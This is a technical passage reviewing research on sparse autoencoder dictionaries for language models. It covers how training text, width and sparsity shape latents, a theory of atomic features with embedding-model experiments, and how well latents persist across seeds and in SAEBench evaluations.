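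A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a feature. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites two examples from language models. Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on general text missed features for refusing requests, while SAEs trained on chat data captured them. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name them all.

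O'Neill and colleagues then trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. They compared these with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width, whose training text was much broader. Across the values of L0 they tried, the medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance. The latents also differed in kind. Here are some of the examples they give, with scores for how well a language model could use a latent's description to pick out the passages that activate it (1 is perfect):

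| Medical SAE | Score | Gemma Scope SAE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | Forms of "get" | 0.99 |
| The femur in bone injuries | 1.00 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | "A" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Hair cells in the ear | 0.91 | Medical images | 0.91 |

These are selected examples, and both dictionaries contain a mix of latents. The medical one, for example, also had a latent for negation. But by these scores alone, the latent for "often" is about as good a unit as the one for mononucleosis.

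The medical SAEs were trained on medical text, so some advantage on it was to be expected. That advantage doesn't show that they describe Gemma better in general, and they would probably do worse on a novel or a recipe.

Training an SAE on a narrower range of text acts much like widening its dictionary, because the same number of latents has fewer topics to cover and can represent more specific concepts. It can also remove general latents. If every training text is medical, and the model adds the same vector $m$ to its activations on all medical text, the SAE can include $m$ in its offset. The offset carries no sparsity penalty, so the dictionary needs no latent for medicine, although a dictionary trained on mixed text might well have one.

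O'Neill and colleagues argue that a narrow domain also reduces splitting and absorption. Their evidence suggests a related claim, that the medical SAEs left out fewer features that lie along single directions than the Gemma Scope SAEs did. A linear function of the activations could predict less of the medical SAEs' reconstruction error. But a dictionary with more latents available for each concept also has more opportunity to split it, and neither lower error nor good descriptions of the latents rule out splitting.

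The benefit of a wider dictionary also depends on the corpus. Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, trained separate SAEs on scientific abstracts, newsgroup posts and Reuters news stories, using the same model to turn each document into a vector. They counted the latents whose descriptions let a language model predict which documents activated them. When only a few latents could be active per document, widening the dictionary raised this count for the abstracts, but often did not for the posts and news stories. Joh and Yu suggest that a larger dictionary helps only if the corpus offers enough support for it. If so, the width beyond which a dictionary gains no more interpretable latents may reflect the corpus more than the model.

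Researchers can also adapt a general SAE to one subject. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) continues training a general SAE on a small collection of text about a subject such as toxic language, so that it can learn concepts that are rare in general text.

Latents learned from one corpus can still be useful on others. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on a collection of clinical questions and passages, using vectors from models that match questions with relevant documents. They report that the descriptions of the latents carried over to collections the SAEs had not been trained on, though these were all medical too.

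A description can still be too narrow. In one of their examples, a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life, the active latents included "kidney stones", "quality of life" and "pandemic impact". The last latent may represent impact in general, and its label may mention a pandemic only because the texts used to describe it often discussed one.

### The text used to interpret a latent

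Dorrell's test of an SAE for GPT-2 small shows how much a latent's apparent meaning can change with the text. On French, German and code, some latents were active only when another latent was, which violates the condition for an optimal dictionary. Dorrell found no such pairs on English Wikipedia or on the web text used to train the SAE. The pairs became more common as the text became less like the training text.

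In one pair that violated the condition on code, one latent responds to islands and beaches in web text, and the other responds to stray spaces. In code, the "stray spaces" latent responds to indentation and the "islands and beaches" latent responds to nested indentation, so the "islands and beaches" latent is active only when the other is. A researcher who examined the pair on web text would call the concepts unrelated, even though on code they would look like a general concept and a more specific one.

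GPT-2 and the SAE have the same weights in both cases. Activations on nested indentation may happen to have a large component along the direction for islands and beaches. If nested code was rare in the SAE's training text, training would have done little to separate the two. Alternatively, GPT-2 may use one direction for both, since they hardly ever occur together. Dorrell's test can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, "islands and beaches" is a good description of when the latent is active in web text, but not of when it is active in general.

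The test also found signs of structure that the dictionary had missed, most clearly in latents that represent formatting or byte-level information in web text but respond to whitespace in code. An SAE trained on code would probably have learned separate latents for this whitespace. Dorrell suggests using the optimality condition as a low-compute check of whether a dictionary suits new text. A violation is a useful warning, but passing the check, as the SAE did on English Wikipedia, doesn't prove that every description still holds.

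This problem is older than SAEs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model, by looking at the ten sentences in each corpus that activated each neuron most. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, it seemed to detect historical events, or perhaps sentences that begin with a date. In novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Across four corpora, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

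Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top-activating sentences for neurons, 82 percent of those for random directions, and 14 percent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern in a direction's top-activating sentences is therefore poor evidence that the direction is one of the model's own units.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the patterns partly by how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together in activation space, and each corpus occupies its own region. The sentences farthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. In another corpus, different sentences lie farthest along the same direction, so the pattern changes.

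Some directions did keep a meaning across corpora. The team checked whether each of 915 words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single corpus, but only 1.9 percent in all four, though chance alone would produce far fewer. So most of the associations found in one corpus were local to it, but a minority seem to be general.

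An SAE latent is inactive on most text, so its top examples are less arbitrary than the sentences farthest along a random direction. But a latent's meaning can still be specific to one kind of text, as the latent for islands and beaches shows. One remedy is to take examples from varied sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of top examples came from at least two of them. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. A researcher would then also have to look at weaker activations.

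### The words around a token

Even within one corpus, different latents can respond to the same token in different contexts. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that is active mostly on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Two other latents respond to apostrophes, one in contractions such as "I'll" and "they'll" and the other in contractions such as "don't" and "won't".

The three apostrophe latents could be fragments of a single feature, but distinguishing between apostrophes would help the model predict what comes next. The model reads from left to right, so after "don" and an apostrophe it should predict "t", while after "they" and an apostrophe the likely endings include "ll", "re" and a few others. When Cunningham and colleagues removed the contribution of the first apostrophe latent, the prediction of "s" fell most, as in "let's" and in possessives. This suggests that the model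 uses that latent to predict a particular ending. If removing the other two latents mainly lowered the predictions of "ll" and "t", there would be good reason to treat all three as separate concepts.

The senses of the word "bank" differ much more. Suppose a layer has a direction $t$ for the word, $m$ for the topic of money and $r$ for the topic of rivers, so that the two senses have the vectors $t + m$ and $t + r$. On mixed text, an SAE might learn one latent for each sense. In a corpus of financial news, every "bank" has the vector $t + m$, and the SAE would probably learn a single latent. A researcher would have to test that latent on text about rivers to tell whether it represents the word or the institution, because both descriptions predict the same activations on financial news.

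One latent in O'Neill and colleagues' medical dictionary shows this ambiguity. They call it the "lapse feature", and both of their examples are about a prolapse, one of a heart valve and the other of the uterus. From these examples, the latent could represent either the letters "lapse" or the medical condition. Testing it on a sentence about a lapsed insurance policy would help to decide.

A context-bound latent can be a finer concept or a fragment, depending on what the model does with the context. Different words are likely to follow the two senses of "bank", so later layers can use the distinction. Separate latents for "bank" in headlines and in article text would each be easy to describe, but they would be fragments if swapping one for the other left the model's predictions unchanged.

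Whether latents are finer concepts or fragments can also depend on what the model is predicting. The apostrophe latents may be finer concepts when the model is predicting the next letters, but fragments when it is judging how informal a text is, because "don't" and "they'll" are both signs of informality.

### Is a level right only for a given kind of text?

One might conclude that no level of division is right in itself, and that a level can be right only relative to a distribution, meaning a specification of which texts occur and how often. An SAE's loss is an average over a distribution, and so is description length. Even the question of whether a feature can be recovered from the activations depends on one. Shi and colleagues score the recovery of feature $i$ as

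$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f_i]}$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's true strength, $\hat{f}_i$ is the strength read back from the activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The score is undefined for a feature that has the same strength on every input, as "medicine" might in a medical corpus.

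A small example shows how much the distribution can matter. Suppose that a network stores two features in one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is either 0 or 1. We can read the first back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$, which works unless both are present and cancel out. If each feature occurs independently with probability $p$, the average squared error for either one is $p^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so

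$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The score is 0.99 in a corpus where each feature occurs in 1 percent of inputs, and 0 in a corpus where each occurs in half of them. This method recovers two features from the first corpus and none from the second, even though the network's weights are identical.

One could reply that the weights stay fixed when the data change. The network in the example adds the same vector for a given feature in every corpus, and any later layers apply the same operations to the result. BERT was also the same model when it processed questions, encyclopedia articles and novels. On this view, different corpora only show different parts of a single mechanism's behavior, and each of the three descriptions of neuron 221 captures part of what that neuron does.

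The reply defends well the claim that a feature can exist independently of the text someone happens to study, but it doesn't establish a single right level of granularity. For example, suppose a neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. On text where the input is always positive, "it copies its input" is a complete and correct description. On text where the input is sometimes negative, the simplest correct description of the same neuron has two cases. Similarly, one variable for "bank" may be enough to explain everything a model does with the word in financial news, while an explanation that also covers travel writing needs two.

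It is more natural to require a description to be correct on the model's own training text than on every possible input, because training adjusted the weights to do well on that text. The possible inputs include random strings of characters, on which the network's behaviour may have no simple explanation, so a description that had to be correct for all of them would probably lead back towards a list of all the neurons.

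Even that choice leaves problems. Chat models learn first from general text and then from conversations, and the result on refusals suggests that dictionaries trained on these two sources can differ in important ways. Rare inputs also count for very little in an average over the training text, though researchers may most want to understand them.

The right granularity for a dictionary depends on the text, but the existence of a particular feature may not. Causal tests on several kinds of text could help identify features that exist regardless of the text. If removing a direction has the same specific effect in prose, code and medical questions, the model probably uses that direction as a unit, no matter which corpus it was first found in. Latents that recur in dictionaries trained on different text would be good candidates for such a test.

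## The case for atomic features

An SAE's latents depend on its width, its sparsity and its training text. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that we should expect much of this variation even if a model has a fixed set of units, which they call atomic features, or atoms. On their account, a small dictionary has room only for the most common atoms, a larger one also has room for some rarer ones, and dictionaries trained on different texts share the atoms that are common in both. They prove that the atoms are unique under certain assumptions, derive three predictions about trained SAEs, and test the predictions on two models.

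### The postulate

The theory assumes that the activation vector of every possible input $x$ is exactly

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of atoms, $a_i$ is the unit-length direction of atom $i$, and $z_i(x)$ is its nonnegative strength. At most $K$ atoms are active on any input. The linear representation hypothesis, as stated at the start, requires only that the sum be approximately correct.

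The directions must also not come close to cancelling. For any list of numbers $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i v_i\, a_i \Big\rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for some fixed positive $\gamma$. The limit is $2K$ because the condition has to rule out two explanations of the same activation. If two different lists of strengths, each with up to $K$ active atoms, gave the same vector, their difference would have up to $2K$ nonzero entries and the directions would cancel exactly. The condition also keeps directions apart. With $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, no two can have a cosine similarity above 0.75.

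An activation can determine its atoms even when they are hard to recover from it. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the number of dimensions must grow nearly quadratically with the number of active features. For sparse optimization, roughly proportional growth can be enough. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a simple cutoff, so it may miss atoms that the activations determine.

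### Why a rival dictionary costs more

Suppose another dictionary has $m$ features, uses at most $k$ of them on any input, satisfies the same kind of condition on cancelling, and reproduces every activation exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that $k$ cannot be smaller than $K$. If $m < M$, the dictionary must use at least $2K$ features on some inputs. If $m = M$ and $k = K$, it is the atomic dictionary with its features in a different order. Other dictionaries can exist with $m \geq M$ and $k \geq K$, where at least one of the inequalities is strict.

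Deleting one atom illustrates the factor of two. Suppose $K$ is 10 and we remove the atom for tennis. To describe a text about tennis, we would have to build the missing direction from the others. Any 20 of the directions are linearly independent, so the replacement would need at least 20 other atoms, twice $K$.

The theorem also requires the strengths to be rich enough. For every set of $K$ atoms, there must be inputs on which those atoms are active, and their strengths must not fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. If $K$ is 2, we can plot the strengths of "tennis" and "France" as points in a plane. Richness fails if the two strengths are always equal, since the points then lie on one line, or if their ratio takes only five values, since the points then lie on five lines.

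The proof uses richness to show that the rival must cover the whole space spanned by any $K$ atoms. The rival has only finitely many sets of $k$ features, and finitely many smaller spaces can't cover a larger one, so one of those sets must span the whole space by itself. That is impossible if $k$ is less than $K$.

If the two dictionaries have the same size and the same limit, we can take two sets of $K$ atoms that share only "tennis". The spaces they span meet along the tennis direction. The rival dictionary has a set of features for each space, and these two sets must share exactly one feature, which points in the tennis direction. Repeating this for every atom shows that the dictionaries are identical.

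For a smaller rival, the proof links each atom to the rival features needed to build it. If $k$ is less than $2K$, any $K$ atoms are together linked to at most $2K - 1$ rival features. Because the atoms are independent, any group of up to $2K$ atoms is linked to at least as many rival features as it has atoms. Peng and colleagues show that, given these two facts, the same is true of groups of every size. By Hall's theorem, a standard result, each atom can then be matched to a rival feature of its own, so the rival has at least $M$ features and so is not smaller.

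The team also published computer-checked versions of its proofs, so the main doubts concern the assumptions.

### Coloured shapes and richness

The network with three colours and three shapes looks like a counterexample. It has six atoms, two of which are active on each input, but nine latents, one for each coloured shape, reproduce every activation with only one active at a time. The nine directions also satisfy the condition on cancelling. Because only one latent is active at a time, the condition applies to pairs of directions, and no pair has a cosine similarity above 0.5.

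However, richness fails for the atoms red and blue because no input contains both. It also fails for blue and square, which do occur together, but always with strength 1, so every blue square gives the same point.

The nine latents work because colour and shape have fixed strengths. If the two strengths varied independently, a "blue square" latent would reconstruct only inputs where they were equal. Blue squares and blue circles would each fill part of a plane, and the two planes would meet along the direction for blue. The argument about shared features would then yield all six atoms, even though red and blue still never occurred together. Recovering the atoms in this example therefore doesn't require full richness.

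In the toy model of Anders, Neo and colleagues, SAEs learned pairs of features even when the features' strengths varied independently. The theorem does not apply to that model, which breaks a different assumption by storing features in opposite directions that cancel.

Few real concepts are likely to meet the full condition. With 131,072 atoms and 128 active at once, the largest width and sparsity setting in the experiments, there are about $10^{439}$ sets of atoms to consider. The theorem concerns all possible inputs, not a particular corpus, so the number of sets alone doesn't rule out meeting the condition. But many of the sets can't occur on any input. If a model has atoms for "dog" and "labrador", no text should activate the second without the first, so any hierarchy breaks the condition. A token also can't start with both S and T. Some properties, such as which of two names comes first,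 are either present or absent and may have only one strength.

Topics probably come closest to meeting the condition. A long text can discuss tennis, tax law and France to almost any degree, and it can mention both red and blue things. The condition is therefore more plausible for vectors that represent whole texts than for a language model's activations on single tokens. But the uniqueness theorem doesn't cover "mathematics" splitting into "algebra" and "geometry", because those concepts form a hierarchy, a case Peng and colleagues deal with separately.

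### The recovery principle

Trained SAEs never reproduce activations exactly, and they may have far fewer latents than a model has atoms. The recovery principle is about these smaller, approximate dictionaries. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. If a dictionary has $m$ latents, at most $K$ of them active, and its squared error is within a constant factor of the minimum, then it recovers every atom with

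$$p_i \ge C\, T(m)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The matching latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and, with a suitable threshold, is active on nearly the same inputs.

The proof starts with a dictionary that keeps the $m$ most common atoms. This dictionary makes errors only where rarer atoms are active, so its average error is at most $K\,T(m)$. A dictionary that misrepresented a very common atom would make errors on many more inputs, and its average error would exceed this bound. Most of the proof shows that no mixture of other latents can replace the missing atom.

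The principle requires less than full richness, but each atom must sometimes occur without any given other atom, and the strengths of the active atoms must cover the full range of combinations. Coloured shapes could meet these conditions if the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, but a concept laid out on a circle does not, because its strengths cover only a curve within that range. Peng and colleagues reply that atoms that tend to be active together can produce such curves by themselves, and they show small groups of latents that trace out dates and colours.

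The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $i^{-2}$, the number of atoms covered grows as $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the dictionary width, so quadrupling the width only doubles the number covered. If frequency falls more slowly than $i^{-1}$, the guarantee covers almost no atoms until the dictionary is nearly as large as the full set of atoms. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath found that latent frequencies in Gemma SAEs fell more slowly than $i^{-1}$, although latents may not have the same frequencies as atoms.

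The constant $C$ is also a problem, because in the published proof it is above $10^{3000}$ for $K = 32$, the lowest limit in the team's experiments. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are fairly weak and report that SAEs trained on simulated data recover a much larger share of the atoms than guaranteed. The principle is more useful as a reason to look for a pattern than as a guarantee that an actual SAE will show it.

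A more basic limitation is that the principle applies only to dictionaries that satisfy the condition on cancelling, which SAE training does not enforce. At unlimited width, a dictionary with one latent per datapoint is an optimum of the usual loss, but it breaks the condition because similar datapoints would have nearly parallel latents. The theory therefore excludes by assumption the dictionaries with the most splitting, and only experiments can show whether trained SAEs avoid them.

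### Parents that disappear and return

Peng and colleagues extend the principle to families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If a family is common enough, a near-optimal dictionary has one latent active for the whole family and one for each child. Their theorem establishes when each latent is active, but not its direction. For instance, a child's direction can contain a negative multiple of the parent's direction if the parent's latent becomes more active to compensate.

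Absorption would shift the child's direction the other way and reduce the parent latent's activation by a fraction of the child's strength. This is impossible on inputs where the child is much stronger than the parent, because the parent latent's activation would have to be negative. The theorem assumes that such inputs exist, allows enough active latents for parent and child to appear together, and does not penalize total activation. The earlier labrador example does not contradict the theorem, because it used fixed strengths and penalized total activation.

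To explain splitting, the team proposes that small dictionaries learn "molecules", latents that combine several atoms. Suppose a model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat":

| Latents for the family | What they represent | Is one active for every pet? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pet, with a little dog and cat | Yes |
| 2 | Pet plus dog; pet plus cat | No |
| 3 | Pet; dog; cat | Yes |

A researcher who stopped at two latents would report that "pet" had split into "dog" and "cat". With a third latent, the general "pet" latent would return. In this example, the general concept is an atom alongside the specific ones, whereas under the "true features" conjecture of Bricken and colleagues, the coarse latent of a small dictionary summarises finer true features.

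### Three tests on embedding models

The team tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search systems can compare with the vectors of other texts. The Gemini vectors have 3,072 dimensions and the Nemotron vectors have 4,096. The team trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each model, doubling the width repeatedly from 512 to 131,072 and raising the number of active latents from 32 in the narrowest SAEs to 128 in the widest.

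The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary have counterparts in every larger one. Two latents can match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Because a latent may have several candidates, the team pairs latents one to one in a way that gives the most pairs, and does this separately for each larger dictionary. A latent is persistent if it has a partner every time. The last column of the table gives a useful comparison, the share of Gemini latents with a partner in an SAE of the same width that differs only in its random seed:

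| Width | Persistent, Gemini (%) | Persistent, Nemotron (%) | Matched under a new seed, Gemini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2 | 50.6 | 91.8 |
| 4,096 | 72.6 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| 32,768 | 48.5 | 38.9 | 54.5 |

The number of persistent Gemini latents grows with dictionary size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as the theory predicts, but the persistent share is highest at the middle size. At a width of 32,768, moving to larger dictionaries loses only slightly more latents than changing the seed does. Common latents are more likely to persist than rare ones, although this link is weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

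The figures vary somewhat with the matching rule. When the team matched latents by an activation correlation of at least 0.7 instead of by direction, 59.7 percent of Gemini latents and 66.4 percent of Nemotron latents persisted at a width of 4,096. A stricter rule counts a pair only if neither latent has another candidate match.

These results are compatible with the many novel latents that Leask and colleagues found, because a wider dictionary can keep most of a narrower one's latents while adding many new ones. Leask and colleagues searched the narrower dictionary for counterparts of the wider one's latents, while Peng and colleagues did the reverse.

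But the figure of about 70 percent comes from dictionaries with few latents relative to the size of the vectors. At a width of 4,096, the Nemotron SAE has as many latents as the model has dimensions. The prediction is also easy to satisfy, because the theory doesn't specify how many latents should persist. A count that stopped growing would be evidence against the theory, but a persistent share of 40 percent fits it about as well as 70 percent.

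The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts share latents. The team trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of text, including one made up of datasets built from Wikipedia and one that excluded those datasets. Between 26 and 59 percent of latents had a match in another SAE. For principal components, the share was at most 15 percent and usually about 1 percent. Even under the stricter matching rule, 25 to 57 percent of SAE latents had a match. Latents common in both mixtures were more likely to match.

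Principal components are a weak comparison, however, because a small change in the data can rotate them freely when the data vary by similar amounts along several directions. Clusters of similar texts would be a harder baseline, since any method that finds clusters might find many of the same ones in both mixtures. But the SAEs also started from different seeds, which would have removed some matches even if the text had been the same, so the difference in text probably had a smaller effect than the figures suggest.

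The third prediction is that large enough dictionaries recover parents and children together. The team used three sets of labels: the first one or two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each label, it chose the best single latent and threshold on one part of the data and computed the F1 score on the rest. At every level of each hierarchy, the average score was highest at a dictionary width of 65,536 or 131,072.

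Words beginning with "a" show a parent disappearing and returning. The table gives the percentage of words in four groups that activate the best "a" latent for Gemini:

| Width | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

Of the three tests, this one best separates the theory from the view that wider dictionaries only divide concepts more finely. But the number of active latents (L0) rose with width. When the team gave the smaller SAEs the largest one's limit of 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, the experiment is stronger evidence that a correct L0 matters than that width alone makes parent features vanish and return.

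Raising the limit helped in some cases, but with 128 active latents, the share of Gemini latents that persisted fell from 59.2 to 43.2 percent at a width of 512 and from 72.6 to 58.7 percent at 4,096. The theory assumes that the limit equals the true $K$, but nobody knows that value, and these two results favour different settings for small dictionaries.

The highest scores don't prove that the latents are atoms. A wider dictionary offers more candidates for each label, so its best candidate may fit better for that reason alone. Results also depend on the researcher's choice of prompt. No dictionary reliably detected continents from city names until the team put the names into questions such as "what continent is Paris in".

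The largest Gemini SAE contains many general latents that stay active alongside specific ones. By comparing when latents were active, the team found 114,762 parent-child pairs, some of which form chains, such as food to potatoes to hash browns and music to jazz to John Coltrane. A parent had to be active on at least about 70 percent of the inputs where its child was active, so it could be inactive on up to about 30 percent of them. Latents for unrelated concepts can also be active together, as Cao and colleagues found.

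### What changes with a new seed

If SAEs recover atoms, two SAEs trained on the same activations should recover the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less overlap than the first results on GPT-2 had suggested. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,072 latents and were trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of latents appeared in both. When they had 32,768 latents and were trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42 percent did.

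Some latents missing from the other SAE were easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its closest counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Across nine SAEs, about 35 percent of latents still appeared in only one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not provide a universal list of the features the model uses.

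Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of the other runs. Between 45 and 52 percent of latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, while 8 to 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. (The paper gives slightly different figures in two places.)

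These results seem to conflict, but the experiments differ in several ways:

| Source | Activations | Type of SAE | Width | Matched in another run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | ReLU | 3,072 | 94 |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | TopK | 4,096 | 87 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK | 16,384 | about 75 |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | TopK | 32,768 | 54.5 |
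| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | TopK | 32,768 | 42 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK | 131,072 | 30 |

Width explains much of the difference. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as an SAE gets wider, even for the same model. The type of SAE matters too. In GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, 81 percent of latents were stable in a ReLU SAE with about 62 active latents, compared with 52 percent in a TopK SAE with 64. But the ReLU SAE's reconstructions explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 percent for the TopK SAE. Allowing more active latents in a TopK SAE also reduced agreement, while longer training increased it up to a point.

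Differences in matching rules probably explain less. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test than the other studies in the table, which compare only decoder directions. They require the encoder and decoder weights to pick out the same counterpart, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. But letting several latents share a partner, instead of pairing them one to one, barely changed the results for either Paulo and Belrose or Gerasimov and colleagues.

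The atomic theory predicts that a wide dictionary will recover common atoms more reliably than rare ones, so falling agreement does not clearly refute it. The unstable latents in GPT-2 were indeed less common, active on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. They more often responded to fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, and stable latents to phrases such as "no longer". Removing stable latents did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower frequency.

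The unstable latents' individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, so they were not just noise. This could happen if each SAE learned different directions within a shared subspace, as when two dictionaries tile the same circle differently. However, the region takes up about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions by the team's measure of effective dimension, so finding it again is less surprising than finding the same plane would be.

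Gerasimov and colleagues show the mechanism more clearly in an artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, although the SAEs found the shared plane. All 100 features exist by construction, but the 20 don't meet the atomic theory's condition, because any three directions in a plane can cancel. A model could therefore have a definite set of features even if SAEs can identify only some of them. The team cautions that it has not shown that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

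### Whether the agreement comes from the model

Two SAEs can also agree because they share a training method or corpus. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Stable latents largely disappeared, although many latents still had descriptions that predicted their activity well. The SAE design and the text were unchanged, so neither is enough to produce the usual agreement. This is good evidence that stable latents depend on something the model has learned.

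Finding the same features across training runs does not show that they are the model's smallest units. SAEs with the same objective can all divide a feature in the same unhelpful way. For example, the SAEs of Makelov and colleagues split the order of two names into fragments that also tended to recur across runs. Persistence across widths is a better test than persistence across seeds, because wider dictionaries have more opportunity to split a latent. But a division that reduces the loss at one width may also reduce it at the next.

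The corpus may also produce some of the agreement in the embedding experiments. One latent under "food" responds to a standard sentence about daily values in a 2,000-calorie diet, and the corpus contains nearly identical copies of that sentence. Almost any method would give such a dense cluster its own direction. Peng and colleagues also found that about 11,000 latents in the largest Gemini SAE, roughly 8 percent, have a counterpart in the Nemotron SAE. Two models that had found the same atoms would be expected to share concepts, but both SAEs learned from the same texts, and Nemotron's developers had used those datasets to fine-tune it. The team does not report a control with random weights, which would help separate these explanations.

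The latents without matches are also hard to interpret. At a width of 32,768, more than half of the latents in each model did not persist. Under the atomic theory, some could be molecules and others rare atoms that an SAE finds only by luck. One Gemini latent at a width of 4,096 looks like a molecule. It responds to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the largest dictionary has more specific latents for these. But the team identifies molecules by treating the largest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for atoms. If a wider dictionary split those latents, the method would count them as molecules too.

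Peng and colleagues name other kinds of activation, such as those inside a language model, as a natural next step. The change could matter a great deal because an embedding summarises a whole text, so many topics can be present in different amounts, as the theory assumes. A language model's activation on one token has to help predict the next, and it includes mutually exclusive facts, such as the token's first letter. Later layers also transform these activations, so researchers could remove a supposed atom and see whether the model loses only the ability that the atom should support. The experiments on embeddings compare directions and activity but don't include such a test.

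## What performance on tasks shows about the right level

According to the atomic theory, the right level is something to discover in the model. Leask and colleagues recommend a more pragmatic approach in practice, which is to use whichever level works best for the task. If one width and one L0 gave the best results on every task, that would be some evidence that the right level is a property of the model. If the best settings differ between tasks, the pragmatic view looks better.

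### How scores change with width and sparsity

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Most of the analysis concerns a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

One test finds the single latent that best matches a labelled concept, such as a profession or a language, and measures how well it predicts the label. RAVEL, an editing test, copies some latents' activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still predicts that people there speak French.

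Two further tests remove latents. For spurious correlation removal, the team trains a classifier on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. They then zero out the latents most closely tied to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart. For targeted probe perturbation, they remove the latents for one class, such as dentists, and check whether only the classifier for dentists gets worse.

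The main trends were as follows:

| Test | Wider dictionary | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | Better | Better |
| Describing latents in words | Better | Often worse |
| Finding a concept with one latent | Little change | Often best at middling values |
| Editing or removing one concept alone | Worse for most designs | Better for editing, mixed for removal |
| Avoiding absorption | Worse | Better |

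No setting was best at everything. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but scores for editing and targeted probe perturbation were highest at an L0 above 400. They decline to combine the scores into one because any weighting would be arbitrary. The main exception to the trends was the Matryoshka SAE, which keeps general latents alongside specific ones. As its width increased, it generally got better at removing spurious correlations, and its absorption got only slightly worse.

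Some of the decline with width could come from undertraining. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens, so with an L0 of 100, the average latent was active on about 12 million of them in the narrowest dictionaries and fewer than 1 million in the widest. But the Matryoshka SAEs were trained for just as long, so undertraining is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

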